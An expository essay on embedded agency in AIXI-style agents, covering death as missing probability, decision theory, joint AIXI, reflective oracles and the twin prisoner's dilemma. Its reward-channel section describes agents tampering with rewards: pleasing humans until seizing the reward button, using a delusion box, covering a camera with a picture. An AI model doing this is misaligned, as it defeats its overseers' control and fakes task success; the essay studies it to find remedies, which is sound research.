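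In *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between a critic and an imaginary defender, Bensinger (2014) suggests that if the robot had spent its life in a laboratory, it would probably expect to go on seeing the laboratory. It might even expect a better view once the camera was out of the way. Studying its own hardware would not correct this, because it could predict every reading of a sensor pointed at its memory chips and still assume that its next decision would draw on undamaged memories.

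The defender in the dialogue suggests punishing the robot whenever it lifts an anvil or goes near a cliff. The critic replies that the robot would learn what its programmers think is dangerous, so it would ignore any danger they had missed. It might also notice that punishment comes only when someone is near the button, and try the cliff when nobody is there. Small punishments at the edge also don't rule out a large reward at the bottom.

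These are good reasons not to rely on punishment for a robot that works alone. Wyeth is more optimistic, because people survived for thousands of years while believing that their minds were separate from their bodies, and evolution seems to have protected them with pain. But those people also saw others die and expected to die themselves, and AIXI needs some counterpart to that expectation.

### Death as missing probability

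AIXI's mixture may already contain one. Some programs produce a few percepts and then never produce another, perhaps because they are stuck in a loop, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. AIXI therefore has to include hypotheses whose probabilities add up to less than 1. After some action, for example, a hypothesis might give a probability of 0.7 to one percept and 0.1 to the only other, which leaves 0.2 unaccounted for. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing amount,

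$$L(h, a) = 1 - \sum_{x} \nu(x \mid h, a),$$

where $x$ runs over the possible percepts, as the probability that the agent dies. Death here means that there are no more percepts and so no more actions.

They prove that an agent values this kind of death exactly as it values being stuck forever in a state with a reward of 0. This follows from the formula for AIXI's policy, without anyone having to assign death a value of 0. The formula multiplies each reward by the probability of receiving it, so a history that never happens contributes nothing, just like a history whose rewards are all zero.

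If an agent is certain to live forever, adding the same constant to all rewards doesn't change which policy is best, because every policy gains the same amount. But if the agent can die, only a policy that keeps it alive collects the constant at every step.

Wyeth and Hutter illustrate this with an environment that has two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the agent receives the reward. The discounts are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing the safe action therefore has a value of 1, while always choosing the risky one has a value of 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …), or 2/3. The table adds a third action, which ends the interaction immediately, and shows what happens when we shift all the rewards by a constant.

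| Constant added | Always safe | Always risky | End at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −3 | −2 | −0.33 | 0 |

With the original rewards, dying at once is the worst option. After we subtract 3 from each reward, it is the best, because death still has a value of 0 and every other option now has a negative value. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death when rewards are between 0 and 1, and seeks it when rewards are negative. They suggest that designers could use this as a safeguard by building an agent that would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, but they acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

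An agent can also become more confident that its world is safe just by surviving, even if the world is dangerous. Suppose it thinks it equally likely that its world is safe or that it has a 10% chance of dying at each step, and that the two worlds look the same otherwise. After it survives 20 steps, the probability of the dangerous world has dropped from 50% to about 11%, since $0.9^{20}$ is only 0.12. Only its own death could be evidence of danger, and it can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death tends to zero along the course of action it actually follows. It can still believe that jumping off a cliff would be fatal, provided it has never jumped.

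Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for treating missing probability as death. They propose that it may instead show ignorance, because a hypothesis that stops making predictions has not predicted that the world will end. One way to act on ignorance is to assume the worst possible rewards. If rewards can be 0 but never negative, this gives the same values as death. In the example, however, no reward is below 1, so the risky policy can't do worse than the safe one. The risky policy's value rises from 2/3 to 4/3, and the agent should take the risk. Adding a constant to every reward also no longer changes the agent's choice, since the worst possible reward shifts by the same amount. The two readings can therefore lead to different actions, and AIXI's mathematics does not settle which reading is right.

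Even on the first reading, AIXI has to learn that a falling anvil would kill it. Bensinger doubts that it would learn this. A program that reproduces everything the agent has seen and then stops when the anvil falls has to be longer than some program that does the same but carries on, so AIXI's preference for simpler programs favours the one that carries on. Wyeth replies that this overlooks programs that stop producing output without an explicit instruction to stop, which may be likely in some cases. AIXI can therefore believe that it could die, but if its percepts have never stopped, it has little evidence about what would stop them.

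### Learning from partial damage

Minor damage might provide that evidence. The defender in *The Problem with AIXI* suggests attaching a magnet to one of the robot's fuses so that the robot can see its arm slow down. A dualist agent can easily learn about damage to an arm, because the movement it observes no longer matches the command it gave. It can treat the arm as part of its environment, like the thermostat's sticking relay.

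Damage to the computer is harder for AIXI to learn about, because it changes the command itself. AIXI weights each environment in its mixture only by how well that environment predicted the percepts, given the actions. If a magnet makes the processor choose a foolish action, that action goes into the history like any other and gives AIXI no evidence about what magnets do.

Wyeth argues that a small extension of AIXI could overcome this. The agent would go back over its percepts, work out what it should have done at each step, and compare this with what its body did. Suppose engineers hold a magnet near the processor 50 times, and in 20 of those trials the robot does something it would not have chosen. In 50 trials without the magnet, this never happens. The hypothesis that magnets interfere with its actions 40% of the time predicts the record far better than the hypothesis that they have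 no effect. If stronger magnets interfere more, the robot has reason to expect that a crushed processor would permanently interfere with all its actions. It could then protect its computer while still believing that its real decisions were made somewhere else.

 

This comparison relies on accurate records. If damage also corrupts the agent's memory of its percepts, the agent will miscalculate what it should have done. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, study agents whose memories the environment can alter and find that in some environments only truly random behaviour is optimal. A real robot can also only approximate AIXI. If it later got a faster processor, it might judge its earlier choices poor and mistake its past limitations for interference.

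A dualist agent might also fail to generalize from partial damage to total damage. Bensinger notes that some people accept that a brain injury impairs the mind and still believe that the death of the brain frees the mind. Experience of minor damage could probably teach a dualist agent to protect its body in familiar conditions, but nobody has proved this for an agent that could exist.

### The reward channel

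A reward reaches a real agent through a physical object, such as a wire or a memory cell, and a capable agent might take control of that object. Soares imagines an agent that receives a reward whenever its camera shows smiling faces. The easiest way for it to get a steady reward is to keep a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera. If people instead give the reward by pressing a button, the agent has a reason to please them until it can take over the button.

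Ring and Orseau made this precise in 2011 with the *delusion box*, a device in the environment that lets an agent rewrite its own observations before they arrive. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.6 per step for doing its task, while the box takes three unrewarded steps to reach and then shows a reward of 1 at every step. Over ten steps, the agent gets 6 from the task or 7 from the box. They argued that a reward-maximising agent would use the box, while an agent that seeks knowledge would not, because it would learn nothing from observations it had chosen itself. In an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Luke Muehlhauser compared the reward-maximisers to rats that could stimulate the reward circuits in their own brains.

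This failure differs from the anvil problem because the agent makes no mistake. Rewards are percepts, so AIXI can correctly predict that a certain action will make them high. An embedded agent with the same goal would have the same incentive, so the fault lies in the goal rather than in dualism. Sutton and Barto's rule that an agent cannot change its reward arbitrarily describes how designers want the reward channel to work, and a clever enough agent may find a way around it.

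Everitt and colleagues use causal diagrams to analyse *reward tampering*. An agent can raise its reward by improving the world, by changing the mechanism that computes the reward, or by feeding that mechanism false information. An agent that plans to maximise whatever number comes out has an incentive to do all three. One remedy is for the agent to judge future events by its present reward function. If a cleaning robot's present function counts clean rooms, a plan to rewrite the function scores badly because the rooms stay dirty. The robot could still cover its camera with a picture of a clean room, since the present function would count the picture too. To prevent that, the reward has to depend on the agent's beliefs about the room rather than directly on the camera image.

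Wyeth and Hutter's extension of AIXI drops the reward signal and lets a designer assign a value to each whole history. They prove that a best policy exists if the value is continuous, which roughly means that events in the distant future make little difference. But a history still consists of actions and percepts, and false percepts can make a bad history look good. Soares concludes that we have to specify goals in terms of the world itself. That is difficult because someone who wants an agent to make diamonds must find the diamonds inside whatever model of physics the agent has learned.

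### A string of bits on the environment's tape

Orseau and Ring went on to remove the boundary altogether. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, start with an agent whose program and memory the environment can rewrite, although a separate machine still runs the program. They then let the environment do the running as well. If we picture the world as a computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes, the agent is just a string of bits on one of the tapes. Let $b_1$ be the string at the start and $b_t$ the string at step $t$. The best agent is the starting string of at most $l$ bits with the highest value $V(b_1)$, where

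$$V(b_{1:t}) = \sum_{b_{t+1}} \rho(b_{t+1} \mid b_{1:t})\,\big[\gamma_{t+1}\,u(b_{1:t+1}) + V(b_{1:t+1})\big].$$

Here $\rho$ gives the probability that the world turns the string into $b_{t+1}$, and $u$ is the value the designers place on what has happened so far. The formula contains no actions or observations.

One of their examples takes place in a grid like the Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a special pattern, its "heart", and $u$ is 1 for as long as the heart survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy it. Suppose the heart has a 90% chance of surviving each step under one design and a 95% chance under another. It lasts 9 more steps on average under the first design and 19 under the second, so the second is better, whether it dodges the moving patterns or hides behind a wall.

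This formula answers several of the objections to AIXI. The agent is never larger than its world, $\rho$ includes the chance that an anvil will destroy it, and it has to reason about itself only when doing so helps. But the agent no longer chooses anything in the usual sense. Orseau and Ring say that only whoever writes the first string makes a genuine choice. Demski and Garrabrant object that this designer considers the world from outside, as AIXI does, while an embedded agent can't step outside to decide how to think. Soares adds that $\rho$ must already describe the designers' beliefs about the world, so the formula explains little about how to learn.

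Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, accept that the approach seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that so few assumptions can lead to useful conclusions about intelligence. Orseau had answered a similar complaint in MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) by saying that the ordinary framework also allows for stones, since a stone is an agent that ignores its inputs and always gives the same output.

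That reply only partly succeeds. A stone counts as an agent in the ordinary framework, but it scores low across many environments. In Orseau and Ring's framework, a block with thick walls and nothing clever inside could be the best possible "agent", unless $\rho$ covers worlds varied enough to defeat it. Wyeth makes much the same point when he says the approach amounts to designing a tool for a task. Less drastic proposals keep the exchange of actions and percepts but change what the agent believes about its own part in it. They include joint AIXI, Self-AIXI, AIXI with reflective oracles and the framework of Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*.

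## Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI's hypotheses give probabilities for its percepts but not for its own actions. The main proposal for softening the boundary between agent and environment is to use a single *joint distribution*, which gives a probability to every sequence of actions and percepts. Anyone who watches an agent from outside already needs one. The visitor who watched the unreliable thermostat, for example, had to treat its choices as evidence about its readings. A joint distribution lets an agent reason about itself in the same way, but it isn't obvious that an agent should.

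### Actions as evidence

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, study an agent whose environment has a hidden state $s$ that can influence both its action $a$ and its next percept $x$. In one of their examples, looking at cat pictures is a way to put off work and also evidence that the air in the room is bad. The joint distribution is

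$$P(s, a, x) = P(s)\,P(a \mid s)\,P(x \mid s, a),$$

and there are two ways to use it to predict what an action will bring:

$$P(x \mid a) = \sum_s P(x \mid s, a)\,P(s \mid a), \qquad P(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_s P(x \mid s, a)\,P(s).$$

*Evidential decision theory* uses the first formula, in which the action can change the agent's beliefs about the hidden state, while *causal decision theory* uses the second, in which it can't. Judea Pearl's "do" notation means deleting $P(a \mid s)$ from the joint distribution, as if something outside the model had set the action.

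Suppose a parasite makes people fond of cats and also makes them ill. It infects 20% of people. Infected people pet a kitten with probability 0.8 and others with probability 0.3. Petting is worth 1, and the illness costs 10. The probability that someone who pets the kitten has the parasite is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.3} = 0.4.$$

| | Pet the kitten | Leave it alone |
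|---|---|---|
| probability of parasite, action as evidence | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| expected value, action as evidence | −3.0 | −0.7 |
| probability of parasite, action as intervention | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| expected value, action as intervention | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Evidential decision theory recommends leaving the kitten alone, and causal decision theory recommends petting it. The causal answer seems right, since avoiding kittens doesn't cure the infection. But the disagreement depends on what the agent already knows. If the parasite affects behavior only by causing an urge to pet kittens, and the agent can feel that urge, then petting the kitten gives no further evidence about the parasite and both theories recommend it.

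Many people have the opposite intuition in Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1 million if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected it to take both. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, the evidential calculation values taking only the opaque box at $900,000 and taking both at $101,000. The causal calculation favours taking both, because the contents are already fixed and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 21% favoured taking one.

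With these prizes, the evidential calculation favours taking one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Everitt and colleagues argue that weaker versions of the problem are common, since employers try to predict whether their staff will be honest, and anyone with a program's source code may be able to predict its behaviour well.

Evidential decision theory has two versions when an agent acts more than once. The agent can treat either its next action alone or its whole plan as evidence about the hidden state. Suppose someone plans to leave the kitten alone today and pet it tomorrow, and that the two choices are independent given whether the person has the parasite. The probability of infection is 0.07 given only today's choice, but 0.16 given the whole plan. Causal decision theory has only one natural extension to repeated actions, because it never treats planned actions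 as evidence about the hidden state.

Both evidential versions require the agent to give every action a probability above zero. Otherwise, as in the example of the five-dollar bill, the agent would divide by zero when it considered an action it was sure not to take.

### Sequence models that trust their own guesses

The same choice between evidence and intervention arises for sequence models, which predict each item in a sequence from the items before it. Language models are the best-known kind. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when such a model learns from recordings of an expert and then acts by following its own predictions.

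In the simplest case, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model that sees only the expert's choices and the results learns, correctly, that the chosen box always contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it then conditions on its own choice, it concludes that the prize is in that box with probability 1. Treating the choice as an intervention gives the correct probability, one half.

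Ortega and colleagues use the term *self-delusion* for a model's mistake of treating its own actions as evidence about the world. Their example is a fast-food assistant that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu, then takes its own sentence as evidence that they are. Their remedy is to treat whatever the model generates as an intervention and whatever comes from outside as evidence, so that the model learns from the effects of its actions and not from the actions themselves. This requires knowing what causes what. For example, if a host put a prize in whichever box the player named, the player's choice would determine where the prize was.

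The ordinary environment function $e$ avoids the delusion because it assigns no probability to actions, so an action cannot change what the agent believes about earlier events. Ortega and colleagues point out that control engineering and reinforcement learning get the right answer for this reason. Keeping the agent out of the model is therefore useful in practice, even when the agent is plainly part of the world.

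However, the mistake in the box game comes from a false belief about who is choosing, and experience can correct it. Suppose the prize moves at random each round, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to be an informed expert or to be guessing. It expects its first box to contain the prize with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The first time it finds a frog instead of the prize, it rules out the expert hypothesis, and the probability drops to the correct value of 0.5. Treating its actions as evidence is harmless in this game once its joint distribution correctly describes how it chooses. The remaining question is whether an agent can learn such a distribution.

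### Joint AIXI

In their paper on embeddedness failures, Wyeth and Hutter examine the most direct way to build this into AIXI. Their *joint AIXI* uses a mixture of programs that generate the whole sequence, including the actions. It then plans with the mixture's probability for each percept given the history and the latest action. A program gains weight by predicting both actions and percepts well, so joint AIXI treats each action as evidence, as the first of the two evidential versions does.

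Wyeth and Hutter test the joint mixture on a very simple environment, where the action is 0 or 1 and the percept is a reward equal to the action. AIXI's usual mixture learns this quickly whatever the agent does, but the joint mixture might not. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability it gives the correct percept keeps dropping below some fixed level less than 1, however many times the agent has seen the percept match its action.

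A case with just two programs shows how this can happen. The first treats the actions as coin tosses and always copies them. The second guesses each action with probability 0.9, then copies it with probability 0.6 and otherwise stops for good. Each time the second program's guess is right and the percept is a copy, the programs' weights change as follows:

$$\text{first: } 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5, \qquad \text{second: } 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54.$$

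After 50 such steps, the second program's weight relative to the first has grown 47-fold, although it is worse at predicting percepts. If the two started with equal weight, the mixture gives the next copy a probability of only about 0.6. A mixture that weighted programs by their percept predictions alone would have given the second program almost no weight. The full mixture also contains programs that predict both actions and percepts well, so misleading it is harder and requires an adversary who picks a sequence of actions that no program could generate.

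Rescaling the probabilities partly repairs this. As in AIXI, some programs stop, so the mixture's probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than 1. *Normalising* scales them up to add up to 1, so that 0.7 and 0.1, for example, become 0.875 and 0.125. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised mixture learns any deterministic environment whose percepts never stop, even if an adversary picks the actions. The original mixture must therefore have failed in the copying environment because it kept returning to a substantial probability that there would be no next percept, not because it expected the wrong one. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that normalising also helps in environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

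These results concern the worst case. In practice joint AIXI would choose its own actions, and it might never produce a harmful sequence. Nobody knows whether it learns to behave well when it follows its own policy. Wyeth and Hutter assume an adversary because joint AIXI's policy is harder to compute than anything in its mixture, so the mixture is not guaranteed to predict what the agent will do.

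### Putting the agent among its own hypotheses

The natural remedy is a set of hypotheses that already includes the agents that reason with it. Adding an agent to an existing set doesn't work, because the agent's best policy depends on the whole set. The addition changes that policy, and the new policy may not be in the set. Two agents that try to include each other in their hypotheses have the same problem.

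*Reflective oracles* make this possible. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than $q$?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. This allows a paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no, which would make either answer false.

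The oracle avoids contradiction by answering at random when the true probability is exactly $q$. When $q$ is 0.5, it answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 with probability 0.5 and neither answer is wrong. If $q$ were 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes with probability 0.7. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved in 2015 that a single oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

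*Reflective AIXI* uses hypotheses that can consult the oracle, including hypotheses about worlds that contain reflective AIXI. Its hypotheses can therefore describe its own actions, so there is no reason to treat those actions as an adversary's. A program can approximate a suitable oracle in the sense that each of its answers eventually stops changing, though nobody can tell when that has happened. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach that may have received less attention than it deserves.

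*Self-AIXI*, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead keeps separate beliefs about its environment and its own policy. At each step it picks the action that would be best if it behaved afterwards as it predicts it will. Each choice improves a little on its predicted behaviour. As it comes to expect these improvements, it in effect plans further ahead, and under certain assumptions it ends up acting like AIXI. Its actions change only its beliefs about its policy, so the competition that caused the joint mixture's errors can't arise. The original proof assumed that the agent's policy was among those it considered, and later work used reflective oracles to find a set of policies for which this is true.

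### Beliefs about whole universes

Self-AIXI can predict itself, but it can't learn anything about its surroundings from what it does. The *embedded Bayesian agents* of Meulemans and colleagues can. Their hypotheses are *universes*, each of which describes the agent and its environment together. If $w(U \mid h)$ is the weight of universe $U$ after history $h$, choosing action $a$ changes the weight to

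$$w(U \mid h, a) = \frac{w(U \mid h)\; U(a \mid h)}{\sum_{U'} w(U' \mid h)\; U'(a \mid h)},$$

and the agent uses the new weights to predict the next percept. Universes in which it would probably have acted this way gain weight.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent that predicts its own actions and plans fully ahead acts exactly like an ordinary agent if its beliefs about its policy are independent of its beliefs about its environment. The two kinds of belief are connected when something in the environment resembles the agent, as when two AI systems share a base model, two animals share genes, or two strangers have found the same solution to a problem. A preference for simple hypotheses encourages connections between them. If a policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, a universe with two copies of it takes little more than 1,000 bits, while a universe with two unrelated policies of that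 size takes about 2,000.

For its predictions to become accurate, the agent needs a *grain of truth*, meaning that its initial beliefs must give some weight to the universe it lives in, itself included. Its predictions of its own actions and percepts then converge to the true probabilities, even if the world and the other agents in it keep changing. Meulemans and colleagues meet this condition either with reflective oracles or with a new oracle that answers questions about the mixture's predictions. The new oracle treats halting programs more faithfully, but it allows only a limited number of planning steps and requires every agent to start with the same beliefs.

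### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Behaviour differs most clearly when an agent plays against a copy of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the agent's reward.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the twin makes the same choice as the agent with probability $p$, whatever that choice is. If the agent treats its action as evidence, cooperating is worth $3p$, and defecting is worth $p + 5(1-p) = 5 - 4p$. Cooperating is better when

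$$3p > 5 - 4p, \quad\text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{5}{7} \approx 0.71.$$

With a perfect copy, the agent earns 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. With a twin that makes the same choice as the agent 60% of the time, the expected payoff is 1.8 for cooperating and 2.6 for defecting, so the agent defects.

If the agent treats its action as an intervention, the twin cooperates with some probability $c$ that doesn't depend on what the agent does. Cooperating is worth $3c$ and defecting is worth $1 + 4c$, so defecting is better by $1 + c$ for every value of $c$. This is the standard conclusion in game theory, where both players defecting is the only *Nash equilibrium*. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no player could gain by changing only its own policy.

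In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. Meulemans and colleagues define an *embedded equilibrium*, in which players don't assume that the others would keep their policies. They instead share an assumption about which policies go together, and each uses it to work out what else would be different if it acted differently. If they assume that twins always act alike, mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium, although it can never be a Nash equilibrium.

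Two identical agents can come to believe that they are twins without being told. Suppose they play a game repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round, so neither has reason to fear retaliation. Each starts with a 10% belief that the other is its copy and a 90% belief that the other is a stranger who chooses actions by tossing a coin. Each round in which their actions match doubles the odds they assign to the other being a copy.

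| Rounds that have matched | Probability of a copy | Probability that the next round matches | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.55 | defect |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.59 | defect |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.65 | defect |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.74 | cooperate |

The agents are identical, so their actions match every time, and they therefore defect for three rounds and cooperate from then on. This simplifies an example from Meulemans and colleagues. In their version, strangers can have any of many policies, and the outcome depends heavily on the agents' starting beliefs. Suppose half of all strangers always defect. A run of mutual defection is then much more likely between strangers, so however long it lasts, it can at most double the original odds that the other agent is a copy. Two agents that start with a 10% belief that they face a copy never get past about 18%, so they defect forever.

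Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in repeated games where everyone sees every move, agents come arbitrarily close to a *subjective* embedded equilibrium if they plan fully ahead, have a grain of truth and never rule out an action completely. In such an equilibrium, each agent does the best it can according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs agree with everything that actually happens. If all the agents use the same mixture, their behaviour also approaches the stronger kind of embedded equilibrium.

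The guarantee is much weaker when agents have different observations and must learn what earns a reward. Any set of deterministic policies can then be a subjective equilibrium for some set of beliefs. An agent may keep to one habit because it believes any change would be disastrous, as AIXI can with a badly chosen programming language. Embedded agents may be more prone to this, because for them a change of habit can itself be evidence that they are in a bad universe.

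### The causal objection

A causal decision theorist will say that the cooperating twin has mistaken evidence of a good result for a cause of it. The twins choose separately, and defecting brings 5 instead of 3 if the other twin cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. An agent that cooperates gains evidence that its twin will too, but it doesn't make the twin cooperate, just as leaving the kitten alone doesn't remove a parasite.

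Meulemans and colleagues reply that causal decision theory is correct for an agent outside the system it models. Such an agent's action affects the system from outside, which is what the "do" operation describes. But an embedded agent's decision is an event inside the universe, and nothing outside sets it. An agent that treats its decision as an outside force ignores evidence about other agents like itself, so it predicts them less accurately and gets 1 when it could have had 3.

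This is convincing as an argument about prediction, because an agent that expects its exact copy to do the opposite is mistaken. It is less convincing as an argument about choice, because two causal reasoners can each correctly predict that both will defect and still see no gain in cooperating alone.

The two sides disagree about what to hold fixed when comparing actions, and the control rule required the same choice before it could place a boundary. If the twin's policy is held fixed, defecting is better. A programmer who writes one policy for both twins can't hold the other twin's policy fixed, and for the programmer cooperating is plainly better. The agent's position is somewhere between these two, which is probably why the dispute has lasted.

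### What remains idealised

All these agents need unlimited computation. Meulemans and colleagues expect that any practical version, such as a neural network trained to predict both actions and percepts, would lose the grain of truth, and they don't know how gracefully its predictions would degrade. Their agents also have to share one oracle, which in effect works out in advance a consistent set of beliefs for the agents to hold about one another. Two systems from different developers would not share such an oracle.

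The joint distribution assigns probabilities to actions too, so an agent that uses it, unlike AIXI, can represent a universe in which a magnet makes its later actions go wrong. But an embedded agent that plans fully ahead ignores the magnet's effect on its actions when it chooses. It replaces its predictions about its own actions with the policy it is evaluating, and so assumes it will carry that policy out. Suppose each of the next ten steps earns 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one, and passing the magnet would make 40% of the choices wrong. The full planner still values the route past the magnet at 10. A variant that plans one step ahead, as Self-AIXI does, and relies on its self-predictions after that would value it at 6.

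The interface doesn't change, because every universe still generates a strict alternation of actions and percepts from sets fixed in advance. The embedded agent's probabilities for each percept, given the history and the action, form an ordinary environment function $e$, and an ordinary agent that believed in $e$ would make the same choices. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge this, but object that the ordinary agent would be certain about a single odd environment in which its choice seems to cause its twin's, whereas the embedded agent is uncertain which of many universes it inhabits. They argue that this uncertainty affects how the agent explores.

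A joint distribution also can't identify the agent's actions by itself, because it treats every symbol in the sequence alike. The distinction between actions and observations has to come from outside the distribution. For a language model, whoever wrote the harness specifies which lines of the transcript are the agent's actions and which are observations.
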